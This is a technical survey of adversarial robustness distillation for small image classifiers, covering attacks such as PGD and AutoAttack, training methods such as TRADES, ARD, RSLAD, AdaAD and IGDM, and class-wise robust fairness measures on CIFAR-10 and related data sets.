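# Adversarial robustness distillation for small neural networks and its unequal protection of classes

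## Robust accuracy, distillation and how differences between classes are measured

Adversarial robustness distillation trains small image classifiers to withstand adversarial attacks. An adversarial attack changes an image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. A large network, the teacher, is first trained against such attacks. A small network, the student, then learns to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities. The technique is meant for phones, drones and other devices that lack the memory and power to run large networks.

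Researchers mostly report a student's accuracy under attack as one average over all test images, which hides wide differences between classes. A student may correctly classify most attacked images of cars but misclassify most attacked images of cats, even though its training data contained equal numbers of both. Robust fairness means that accuracy under attack is similar across classes.

### Attacks and robust accuracy

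Take an image $x$ of class $c$ that a classifier labels correctly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example for it as any image $z$ with

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $g_k$ is the network's raw score, or logit, for class $k$, and $d$ is a measure of distance. The distance and the limit $\epsilon$ together make up the threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual choice is the L-infinity distance with a limit of 8/255. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, on a scale from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift all 3,072 values at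 once but none of them by more than 8 levels. The limit is a stand-in for "a person would see the same picture", and it leaves out rotations, stickers and changes of lighting.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both testing and training. It repeats one update:

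$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

The attack begins at a random point within the permitted distance of the original image. At each step, it computes the gradient of the network's loss $L$ with respect to each colour value, keeps only the gradient's sign, and moves the value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. Suppose a colour value of 100 starts at 103 and its gradient stays positive. Steps of size 2 take it to 105 and 107. The next step would give 109, so the projection sets it to 108, the maximum permitted.

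Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 in training and twenty in their hardest test on CIFAR-10. Their wide network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. After the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step, it classified 56.1% correctly. Another common attack, C&W, is named after its inventors, Carlini and Wagner, and targets the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after an attack, depends on the attack used, so it is hard to interpret unless the attack is specified.

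PGD can also overestimate robustness. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, found that the final losses were tightly clustered, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Croce and Hein later traced overestimates of robustness to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD cannot use it to choose a direction. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the network's decisions.

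Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that start with a step size of $2\epsilon$, halve it when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One maximizes cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if none of the four attacks succeeds on it. On 49 published networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all cases but one, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points. One defence scored 79.67% against the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.22% against the full set. Croce and Hein present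 AutoAttack as a minimal test, which seems right, since any robust accuracy is an upper estimate that an untried attack may still lower.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacks while it learns. Its objective nests one optimization inside another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

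The inner maximization is the attack, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images. Each training step perturbs the current batch to raise the network's loss, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower it. Because the weights keep changing, the attack must be rerun at every step. This typically slows training more than tenfold, according to Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. The expectation is an average over images, so the objective does not favour even results across classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) attributes much of the disparity between classes to this.

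Zhang and colleagues split the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change can carry them across. Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each. In the form that Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, give, the objective is

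$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathrm{CE}(y, f(x)) + \lambda \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\right)\right].$$

CE is the cross-entropy, $x'$ is the attacked image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_k p_k \log (p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they become more different. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight as $1/\lambda$, so the notation differs between papers.) The second term penalizes any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, and it does not use the true label.

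The weight controls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean images. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. For the much larger WideResNet-34-10, they used a weight of 6 and reported 56.43% robust accuracy under a long PGD attack. A later evaluation with AutoAttack lowered that figure to 53.08%.

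### Networks, data sets and the cost of being small

The usual teacher on CIFAR-10 is WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers, ten times the standard width and about 46 million parameters. The usual students are ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, and MobileNetV2, which was designed for mobile devices and has about 2.3 million in its CIFAR-10 version. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* that the WideResNet has about 20 times as many parameters as MobileNetV2 and uses about 70 times as many arithmetic operations. Teachers have since become larger, and Lee and Chung tested a WideResNet-94-16 with a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack. A stronger teacher does not reliably produce a stronger student, however.

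Small networks gain less from adversarial training than large ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports that, with TRADES training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.08% for WideResNet-34-10, 49.23% for ResNet-18 and 47.17% for MobileNetV2. The advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training also shrank, from 3.4 points on ResNet-18 to less than one point on MobileNetV2.

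Mądry and colleagues give a geometric explanation. A simple boundary may be enough to separate the clean images of two classes. A robust boundary must avoid the whole box of permitted changes around every image, so it must bend much more, which takes more capacity. They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a very small network whose convolutional layers had two and four filters. The network was accurate when trained on clean digits, but put every image in the same class when trained against PGD. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to capacity in this sense, though. With plain adversarial training, the MobileNetV2 of Zi and colleagues scored slightly higher than their ResNet-18 (46.32% against 45.83%) with about a fifth of the parameters.

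Most experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, or CIFAR-100, which spreads the same numbers over 100 classes. Some add SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). Accuracy for a single class is less precise when that class has fewer test images. One image changes a class's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class, and by a full point on CIFAR-100, which has 100.

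### Soft labels and temperature

Ordinary knowledge distillation, without attacks, goes back in its present form to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier turns its logits $z_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1, at which logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.9 sharpens them slightly to about 0.70, 0.23 and 0.08, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the classes never changes. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) describes how a very high temperature brings all the probabilities close to $1/N$ for $N$ classes, while a very low one puts nearly all the probability on a single class.

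The full set of probabilities is called a soft label, whereas a hard label gives only the correct class. Even the small probabilities in a soft label show which other classes an image resembles. For example, one handwritten 2 may have a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, while another 2 has the reverse. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) makes the related point that high probabilities on several classes suggest the image lies near the boundary between them. Attackers exploit such images, so these probabilities are relevant to robustness.

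With $S^\tau$ and $T^\tau$ for the outputs of student and teacher at temperature $\tau$, the usual loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, S(x)) + \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(T^\tau(x)\,\|\,S^\tau(x)\right).$$

The weight $\alpha$ divides the student's training between the true label and the teacher. The factor $\tau^2$ is there because gradients from the soft labels shrink roughly as $1/\tau^2$, and without it every change of temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. (Many papers print the student first inside the KL brackets. The teacher-first order matches the cross-entropy that Hinton and colleagues minimized.)

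Suppose the teacher's soft label is (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and the student's output is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). The divergence is about 0.07, and it reaches zero when the student's output matches the soft label. Cross-entropy with the hard label is about 0.69 for the same output and keeps falling until the first class has probability 1. A soft label therefore sets a target for the student's confidence on each image. If the teacher has low confidence on most cat images, its soft labels train the student to have low confidence on them too.

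Hinton and colleagues found that soft labels can pass much of what a large teacher network has learned to a smaller student. On MNIST, the teacher made 67 test errors and a smaller network trained without soft labels made 146. Trained with the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20, the smaller network made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 test 3s, mostly because its bias term for that class was too low, but only 14 after they corrected the term. It had learned to recognize most 3s from the soft labels on other digits. Adversarial robustness distillation keeps the general form of this distillation loss but uses a robust network as the teacher and includes attacked images among the student's inputs.

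### Measuring robustness class by class

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) observed that earlier work mainly reported accuracy and robustness averaged over all classes. Both differ between classes even when the data set has equally many images of each. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation from the Perspective of Robust Fairness*, by Yue, Mou and colleagues, uses three quantities to describe these differences. Worst-class robustness is the lowest robust accuracy of any class. The normalized standard deviation (NSD) is the standard deviation of the class-wise robust accuracies divided by their mean, so a lower value means robustness is more even across classes. The inheritance ratio is the student's robust accuracy on a class divided by the teacher's on the same class.

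NSD can fall for two quite different reasons, as some invented figures for a four-class problem show.

| Invented network | Robust accuracy by class (%) | Mean | Standard deviation | NSD | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12, 20, 28, 36 | 24 | 8.9 | 0.37 | 12 |
| Smaller spread | 18, 22, 26, 30 | 24 | 4.5 | 0.19 | 18 |
| Higher mean | 36, 44, 52, 60 | 48 | 8.9 | 0.19 | 36 |

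Both changes halve the NSD. In the first, the hard classes gain what the easy classes lose. In the second, every class gains 24 points and the gap between best and worst stays the same. NSD can even improve while the weakest class gets worse. Accuracies of 11, 26, 28 and 28 give an NSD of 0.31, below the starting 0.37, although the worst class has dropped a point. A fall in NSD is therefore hard to interpret without the mean and worst-class accuracy. Some software also divides by one less than the number of classes when computing the standard deviation, which raises the NSD by about 5% for ten classes.

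The inheritance ratio makes the same loss in percentage points look worse on hard classes. If the teacher reaches 25% on a class and the student 20%, the ratio is 0.80, but if they reach 80% and 75%, it is 0.94. This matters when comparing the ratios that Yue and colleagues report for one distillation method, about 0.73 for cat and 0.93 for car. The ratio can exceed 1, and it compares only totals, so a ratio of 1 does not mean that the teacher and student are robust on the same images.

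Yue and colleagues justify focusing on the weakest class by appealing to the "buckets effect", the idea that a system is only as secure as its weakest component. Their example is a driving system that resists attacks on images of inanimate objects but not on images of pedestrians. An attacker who can choose which kind of object to tamper with will choose the one where attacks succeed most often, so the average understates the danger. For one adversarially trained network, *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports a robust error (the share of images misclassified under PGD) of 56.4% on average, 34.3% for cars and 82.4% for cats. The network misclassified nearly a third of the cat images before any attack, so the attack accounts for only part of the 82.4%. The argument also depends on the attacker being able to choose a class and caring about the weakest one. If images arrive at random and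 all mistakes are equally serious, the average is the better summary.

Robust fairness compares the classes that a network has to tell apart, which in CIFAR-10 are types of animals and vehicles. Research on fairness between social groups instead examines whether a system's errors fall unequally on people according to attributes such as gender or race. One of its measures, equalized odds, compares error rates between groups. In a task that involves people, a network could be equally robust on all its classes and still make more errors for one group than for another.

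## How a student learns robustness from a teacher

In adversarial robustness distillation, the teacher's weights stay fixed while the student trains, usually for 200 or 300 passes over the training images. The simplest method is Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), by Goldblum and colleagues. Most later methods keep its overall procedure but change how the attacked images are generated, which images the teacher receives, or which outputs the student must match.

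### One training step

ARD repeats four operations on each small batch of training images.

1. PGD attacks the student. For a clean image $x$ with true label $y$, it looks for an attacked image $x'$ within the permitted distance that raises the student's cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 this takes ten steps of size 2/255 within a limit of 8/255.
2. The teacher receives the clean image and returns a soft label.
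3. The loss measures how far the student's output on the attacked image lies from that soft label.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the student's weights to lower the loss.

As in adversarial training, making the attack is the inner step and lowering the loss is the outer step. The full objective minimizes the average over images of

$$\alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S^\tau(x'),T^\tau(x)\right)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\left(y,S^\tau(x)\right),$$

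$$\text{where}\quad x'=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\left(y,S^\tau(x')\right).$$

The symbols are those of the ordinary distillation loss, with $\alpha$ as the weight on the teacher. (The formulas in this section keep the student-first order that the papers print inside the KL brackets.)

Suppose the teacher assigns a clean cat image probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for frog, and the attack has moved the student's output to 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. At a temperature of 1, the gradient of the teacher-first divergence with respect to the student's logits is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's, which gives −0.37, 0.26 and 0.11. The update raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. With the hard label the differences would be −0.70, 0.50 and 0.20, so the soft label pushes the student less strongly towards "cat".

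The student learns to match the teacher's output on the clean image $x$ even when its own input is an attacked version of $x$. The teacher's output is the target for every image in the permitted box around $x$, just as the true label is in ordinary adversarial training.

Goldblum and colleagues mostly set $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the true label from the loss, though the attack still uses it. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.95 for a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 82.63% to 84.70% and cut robust accuracy from 50.42% to 46.28%. On CIFAR-100 they set $\alpha$ to 0.93, which gives the true label a small weight in the loss.

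The attack takes up nearly all the training time. An ARD run took 41.06 hours on one graphics card, and plain adversarial training took 41.09. The teacher adds almost no time because it processes only clean images, so its outputs can be stored in advance. Using four attack steps in training instead of ten lowers the student's robust accuracy from 50.42% to 46.49%. A faster version of ARD gets the gradients for the attack and for the weights from the same computation. It took 5.15 hours and reached 37.07% robust accuracy, compared with 23.13% for adversarial training sped up the same way.

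### Why the student needs attacked images

Before ARD, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* proposed obtaining robustness from soft labels alone. In this "defensive distillation", a first network trains on true labels at a high temperature. A second network of the same architecture then trains on the first one's soft labels at the same temperature, and runs at a temperature of 1 after training. Neither network trains on attacked images.

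Returning to a temperature of 1 has the same effect as multiplying the logits by a large constant, and it hides the gradients that many attacks rely on. If the second network gives logits of 60, 30 and 0, the probabilities at a temperature of 30 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 1, the first class gets practically all the probability and the next one about $10^{-13}$, so the gradient of the cross-entropy almost vanishes. But the decision boundary has not moved away from the images, and Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with attacks under three distance measures.

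Goldblum and colleagues confirmed the failure with PGD. Their ordinary ResNet-18 teacher classified 94.75% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. Students distilled from it at a temperature of 30 also scored 0.0% under attack. (Since PGD uses only the gradient's sign, a tiny gradient is enough for it.)

A robust teacher can make its student robust, but not reliably. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 44.46% robust accuracy produced a MobileNetV2 student with 38.21%, even though the student was trained only on clean images. The more robust WideResNet-34-10 teachers produced much less robust students. One trained with TRADES, with 56.61% robust accuracy, produced a student with 21.69%, and one trained with plain adversarial training produced a student with 5.46%. On CIFAR-100, a teacher with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with only 1.30%. Putting even a little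 weight on the true label also reduced robustness. With the ResNet-18 teacher, a 1% weight lowered the student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 28.36%, and a 5% weight lowered it to 9.65%.

Clean distillation trains the student to match the teacher's output on the training images, but it doesn't control how quickly the student's output changes between them. A student can therefore agree with its teacher on every clean image and still change its decision when an image is altered slightly. Consistent with this explanation, random crops and flips, which give the student more points at which to match the teacher, raised robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%.

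In the reverse experiment, ARD used attacked images but an ordinary, non-robust ResNet-18 as teacher, and MobileNetV2 reached 44.61% robust accuracy. It reached 46.90% with adversarial training and no teacher, and 50.22% with ARD and the robust ResNet-18. Since the robust teacher added only about three points and the non-robust one removed about two, most of the student's robustness comes from the attacks in its own training.

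### Replacing the true label in both steps

In ARD, the true label still directs the attack. Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), by Zi and colleagues, removes it from the inner and the outer step:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x),T(x)\right)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x'),T(x)\right),$$

$$\text{where}\quad x'=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x'),T(x)\right).$$

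The student matches the teacher's clean soft label on both the clean and the attacked image, at a temperature of 1. (The paper's main equation has $S(x)$ in the inner step. This must be a misprint, since the quantity would then not depend on $x'$ and there would be nothing to maximize. The paper's own table of losses has $S(x')$.)

ARD's attack lowers the student's probability for the true class, whereas the attack in RSLAD's new inner step moves the student's output away from the teacher's in any direction. For instance, it can shift probability between two wrong classes. In principle, it could also make the student more confident in the correct class than the teacher is.

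Zi and colleagues tested whether other soft labels work as well as a robust teacher's. They trained ResNet-18 students with RSLAD's loss and three sources of labels. Labels from a robust teacher led to an accuracy of 51.49% under AutoAttack. Label smoothing, which spreads a fixed share of the probability over the wrong classes, led to 47.88%, and labels from a non-robust teacher led to 42.87%. The smoothed labels also caused robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images late in training while it still rises on the training images. By the end of training, the student with smoothed labels had dropped to 43.92%, while the student with robust labels was still at 51.32%. The gain therefore depends on how a robust teacher distributes the probability among the classes, and not just on the labels being soft.

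The evidence conflicts on whether RSLAD's changes to the attack and the loss each help. Goldblum and colleagues had already tried an attack that maximizes the KL divergence, and found that it lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. They also found that an extra KL term on clean images raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy sharply. Zi and colleagues instead measured gains from both changes. Under AutoAttack, ARD reached 49.70% accuracy when trained for as long as RSLAD. Using RSLAD's attack with ARD's loss raised this to 50.35%, using RSLAD's loss with ARD's attack raised it to 49.94%, and the full RSLAD method reached 51.49%. The gain from the new loss alone is only 24 test images, which is weak evidence, but the combination does seem to help. ARD ran at a temperature of 30 and RSLAD at 1, which may explain part of the disagreement.

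*On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) added true labels back into RSLAD, which uses only the teacher's labels, and found that true labels raised accuracy on clean images, whereas the teacher's labels raised robustness. The best compromise gave the two nearly equal weight, though a developer who cares only about robustness to attacks would use the teacher's labels alone.

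### Querying the teacher on attacked images

A teacher that receives only clean images gives a target that does not reflect the attack's effect. The teacher can be given the attacked image instead, but its prediction may then be wrong. In *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) found that a teacher's accuracy fell steadily on the attacked images its student generated during training. The teacher had trained on attacks against itself, and the student's attacks became harder as the student improved.

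Their method, Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD), adds the student's own clean output as a second target:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\left(y,S(x)\right)+(1-\lambda)\tau^2\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(S^\tau(x'),T^\tau(x)\right)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S^\tau(x'),S^\tau(x)\right)\right],$$

$$\gamma=1-T_y(x')^{\beta}.$$

The attack is the same as ARD's. $T_y(x')$ is the probability that the teacher gives to the true class on the attacked image, $\lambda$ is the weight on the true label (zero in the CIFAR experiments), and $\beta$ controls how fast the student's own output gains influence. When $T_y(x') = 1$, $\gamma$ is zero and the loss reduces to ARD's. The experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, which makes the adjustment gentle, with $\gamma$ at about 0.07 when the teacher's probability is 0.5 and only about 0.37 when it is 0.01. For the first 60 of 200 training passes on CIFAR-10, $\gamma$ stays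 at zero because an untrained student's output is no more reliable than a mistaken teacher's.

Zi and colleagues write this loss differently, multiplying the teacher's term by $T_y(x')^{\beta}$. In the original, the version that extends ARD keeps the teacher's term at full weight. A second version reduces that weight, but it extends a method with two teachers, one robust and one ordinary, which both receive the attacked image.

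The argument for IAD fits this second version better. ARD never uses the teacher's output on $x'$, so errors there cannot enter its labels directly and can only indicate that the teacher's clean output is a poor target for the whole box. The results are compatible with this reading. With TRADES-trained teachers, the version that extends ARD scored 50.17% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and the two-teacher version scored 48.91%, though the two differ in more than the image the teacher receives. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* reports that a student trained with RSLAD, which queries the teacher on clean images, is partly robust even when the teacher is not robust at all.

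AdaAD, which Huang, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, goes the other way and uses the teacher's output on the attacked image in both steps. *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (2024) describes it as bringing the teacher into the generation of the attack. The inner step looks for the point where student and teacher disagree most, and the outer step reduces the disagreement there:

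$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x'),T(x')\right)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x),T(x)\right),$$

$$\text{where}\quad x'=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x'),T(x')\right).$$

*Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (Lee, Cho and Kim, 2023) reports that the AdaAD implementation always sets $\lambda$ to 1, so only attacked images count toward the training loss. In the paper's test on CIFAR-100, lowering $\lambda$ to 0.25 raised clean accuracy from 64.4% to 66.5% but cut accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.8% to 25.5%.

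AdaAD is slow and memory-intensive because every PGD step needs a gradient through the large teacher as well as the student. Lee and colleagues measured 10.62 minutes per pass over CIFAR-100, compared with 2.26 minutes when PGD attacked the student alone, and AdaAD used more than twice the memory. Attacking the student alone reduced AutoAttack accuracy from 28.06% to 25.62%, so including the teacher in the attack does improve robustness. But the benefit may depend on the student. With the same teacher and a MobileNetV2 student, AdaAD reached 23.80%, below RSLAD's 26.18%.

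### Using a second teacher

A student that imitates only a robust teacher also inherits the teacher's lower accuracy on clean images. Multi-Teacher Adversarial Robustness Distillation (MTARD), by Zhao and colleagues (2022), therefore uses an ordinary teacher for clean images and a robust one for attacked images. The loss has a KL-divergence term for each teacher.

The two terms conflict, so the result depends heavily on their relative weight. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023), a later version of the method, adjusts the balance during training. One algorithm balances the teachers using the entropy of their outputs (how evenly they spread probability over the classes), and another balances the student's learning by normalizing the two losses. An older multi-teacher method, which averages the teachers' logits and uses the average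 for all images, was less suited to the task.

*Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024) notes that MTARD achieves high clean accuracy but is seldom the most robust method. In the paper's experiments, clean and robust accuracy both improved with more teachers, and with teachers that differed in architecture and training algorithm. Adding teachers requires more computation, and MTARD's balance of clean and robust accuracy partly reflects a preference about which errors matter.

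### Matching gradients as well as outputs

All the losses so far compare outputs at individual points. The Indirect Gradient Distillation Module (IGDM), by Lee and colleagues, also compares how the outputs change when the image changes. The reason is clear from a bound on the difference between teacher and student at a nearby point $x+\delta$, for a small change $\delta$:

$$\|T(x+\delta)-S(x+\delta)\|\le\|T(x)-S(x)\|+\left\|\left(\frac{\partial T(x)}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\delta\right\|.$$

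The first term is small if the two networks agree on the clean image. The second is small if they have similar input gradients, which measure how the output changes with each colour value. Distillation on clean images reduces only the first term.

The bound treats both networks as nearly linear within the permitted box. For three robust teachers, Lee and colleagues found that the linear approximation missed the actual output by only 1.2% to 1.6% under random noise of the permitted size. In an ordinary network the error grew throughout training. Near-linearity also means that the gradient does not have to be computed. The difference between the outputs on two opposite sides of $x$ is approximately

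$$f(x+\delta)-f(x-\delta)\approx2\left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\delta,$$

so IGDM matches that difference:

$$L_{\mathrm{IGDM}}=D\left(S(x+\delta)-S(x-\delta),\;T(x+\delta)-T(x-\delta)\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change the attack found, and $D$ is a measure of discrepancy such as the KL divergence. The full loss adds a weighted $L_{\mathrm{IGDM}}$ to the loss of an existing method, such as ARD, RSLAD or AdaAD, and keeps that method's inner step.

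One control experiment matched the computed gradients directly. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 student, this raised ARD's AutoAttack accuracy from 24.77% to 25.33% at best, while IGDM reached 28.79%. Large weights on the new term damaged training. Another control replaced the teacher's output difference with zero, which trains the student's output to stay constant, much as TRADES does. That left robust accuracy near 26% and lowered clean accuracy. IGDM's gain must therefore come largely from how the teacher's outputs change within the box, even though those changes are small.

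IGDM also reduces the need for AdaAD's slow attack. With IGDM added and only the student attacked, AdaAD scored 29.34% and took 3.36 minutes per pass. Full AdaAD scored 28.06% and took more than three times as long.

The table compares the main settings of the six methods.

| Method | What the attack maximizes | Image given to the teacher | True label in the loss | Teachers | What the student matches |
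|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | Cross-entropy with the true label | Clean | Optional, usually absent | One robust | Outputs |
| IAD (version based on ARD) | Cross-entropy with the true label | Clean for the soft label, attacked for the weight | Optional, usually absent | One robust | Outputs of the teacher and, where the teacher does badly, its own clean output |
| RSLAD | Divergence from the teacher's clean output | Clean | Absent | One robust | Outputs |
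| MTARD | Cross-entropy with the true label | Clean for one teacher, attacked for the other | Absent | One ordinary, one robust | Outputs |
| AdaAD | Divergence from the teacher's output on the same attacked image | Attacked | Absent | One robust | Outputs |
| IGDM | As in the method it extends | Two opposite changes of the image, besides those the extended method uses | As in the method it extends | One robust | Outputs and, indirectly, input gradients |

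### Many students, certificates and internal representations

Each of these methods trains one student at a time, so a manufacturer with several devices would have to repeat the whole run, including the attacks, for every network size. *ProARD* (2025) instead uses progressive distillation to produce a wide range of robust students.

Certified robustness is a stricter goal because it requires a proof, called a certificate, that no permitted change to a given image alters the network's decision. A student that matches its teacher on images attacked with PGD has no such proof, even if the teacher has one, because the other permitted changes remain unchecked. Certified distillation therefore needs a guarantee that covers every permitted change, which none of the losses above provides.

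Another extension uses an information bottleneck, which trains the network's internal representation of the image to keep what helps predict the class and discard the rest, which might include details that an attacker could exploit. Kuang, Liu and colleagues combined this idea with adversarial distillation in 2023.

### Average accuracy with and without a teacher

The early results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2019, Goldblum and colleagues found that MobileNetV2 reached 50.42% accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 when trained with ARD, compared with 46.90% with adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 27.64% with ARD and 22.80% with adversarial training. These tests predate AutoAttack.

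Some ARD students were more robust than their teachers. One ResNet-18 teacher had a robust accuracy of 44.46%, while the ResNet-18 student distilled from it reached 51.21%. That teacher was weak, however, and less robust than the much smaller MobileNetV2 adversarially trained in the same study. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with a better-trained ResNet-18 teacher and tested robustness with AutoAttack, the gain was much smaller. The teacher scored 46.70%, the ARD student 48.05% and the IAD student 48.66%. A second round of training with soft labels can evidently improve a network of the same size, so not all of the benefit of distillation comes from the teacher's greater capacity.

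Later comparisons use larger teachers and measure robustness with AutoAttack. The next table covers three of them, listing the ResNet-18 student's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and then its accuracy under AutoAttack. Zi and colleagues used a WideResNet-34-10 teacher trained with TRADES. Lee and colleagues used a WideResNet-34-10 trained with Low Temperature Distillation, and Lee and Chung used a deeper network trained with the same method.

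| Training method | Zi and colleagues (%) | Lee and colleagues (%) | Lee and Chung (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 83.38 / 45.83 | 84.52 / 41.12 | 84.27 / 40.85 |
| TRADES, no teacher | 81.93 / 49.23 | 82.46 / 47.09 | 82.70 / 46.46 |
| ARD | 83.93 / 49.19 | 85.04 / 49.49 | 85.57 / 48.78 |
| IAD | 83.24 / 49.10 | 84.33 / 50.09 | 84.64 / 48.67 |
| RSLAD | 83.38 / 51.49 | 83.59 / 52.13 | 84.12 / 50.58 |
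| AdaAD | not tested | 84.74 / 52.79 | 85.10 / 52.43 |
| IGDM | not tested | 84.83 / 54.02 | 85.31 / 52.55 |

Every method compares well with plain adversarial training. TRADES, which uses no teacher, is harder to beat. In the experiments of Zi and colleagues, neither ARD nor IAD was more robust than TRADES, though both had higher clean accuracy. RSLAD beat TRADES by 2.3 points under AutoAttack. In the two newer comparisons, all the methods were more robust than TRADES, and the best gained six or seven points in robustness and two or three on clean images. Lee and colleagues' student, trained with IGDM, closed about 70% of the gap between TRADES and the student's teacher, which scores 56.94%.

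The newest methods are harder to rank. IGDM leads AdaAD by 1.2 points in one column and by 0.1 in the other. Using the same deeper teacher, Lee and colleagues reported 53.45% for IGDM, while Lee and Chung later reported 52.55%. This 0.9-point difference between two runs of nominally the same method is far larger than IGDM's smaller lead over AdaAD.

Distillation also helps MobileNetV2. Lee and colleagues report that replacing TRADES with AdaAD with IGDM, using the teacher from the middle column of the table, raises its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.88% to 52.15% and its clean accuracy from 81.57% to 84.27%. The advantage is larger on CIFAR-100, where their best ResNet-18 student reached 30.32% under AutoAttack and 64.44% on clean images, compared with 22.02% and 53.56% for TRADES. On Tiny-ImageNet, the highest recent figure is 23.42%, from Lee and Chung, compared with 13.33% for TRADES.

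SVHN is an exception. Lee and colleagues obtained 50.74% on it with TRADES, but between 47% and 49% with ARD, IAD and RSLAD. AdaAD reached 52.93%. The teacher scored only 54.28%, so the students had little to gain from it.

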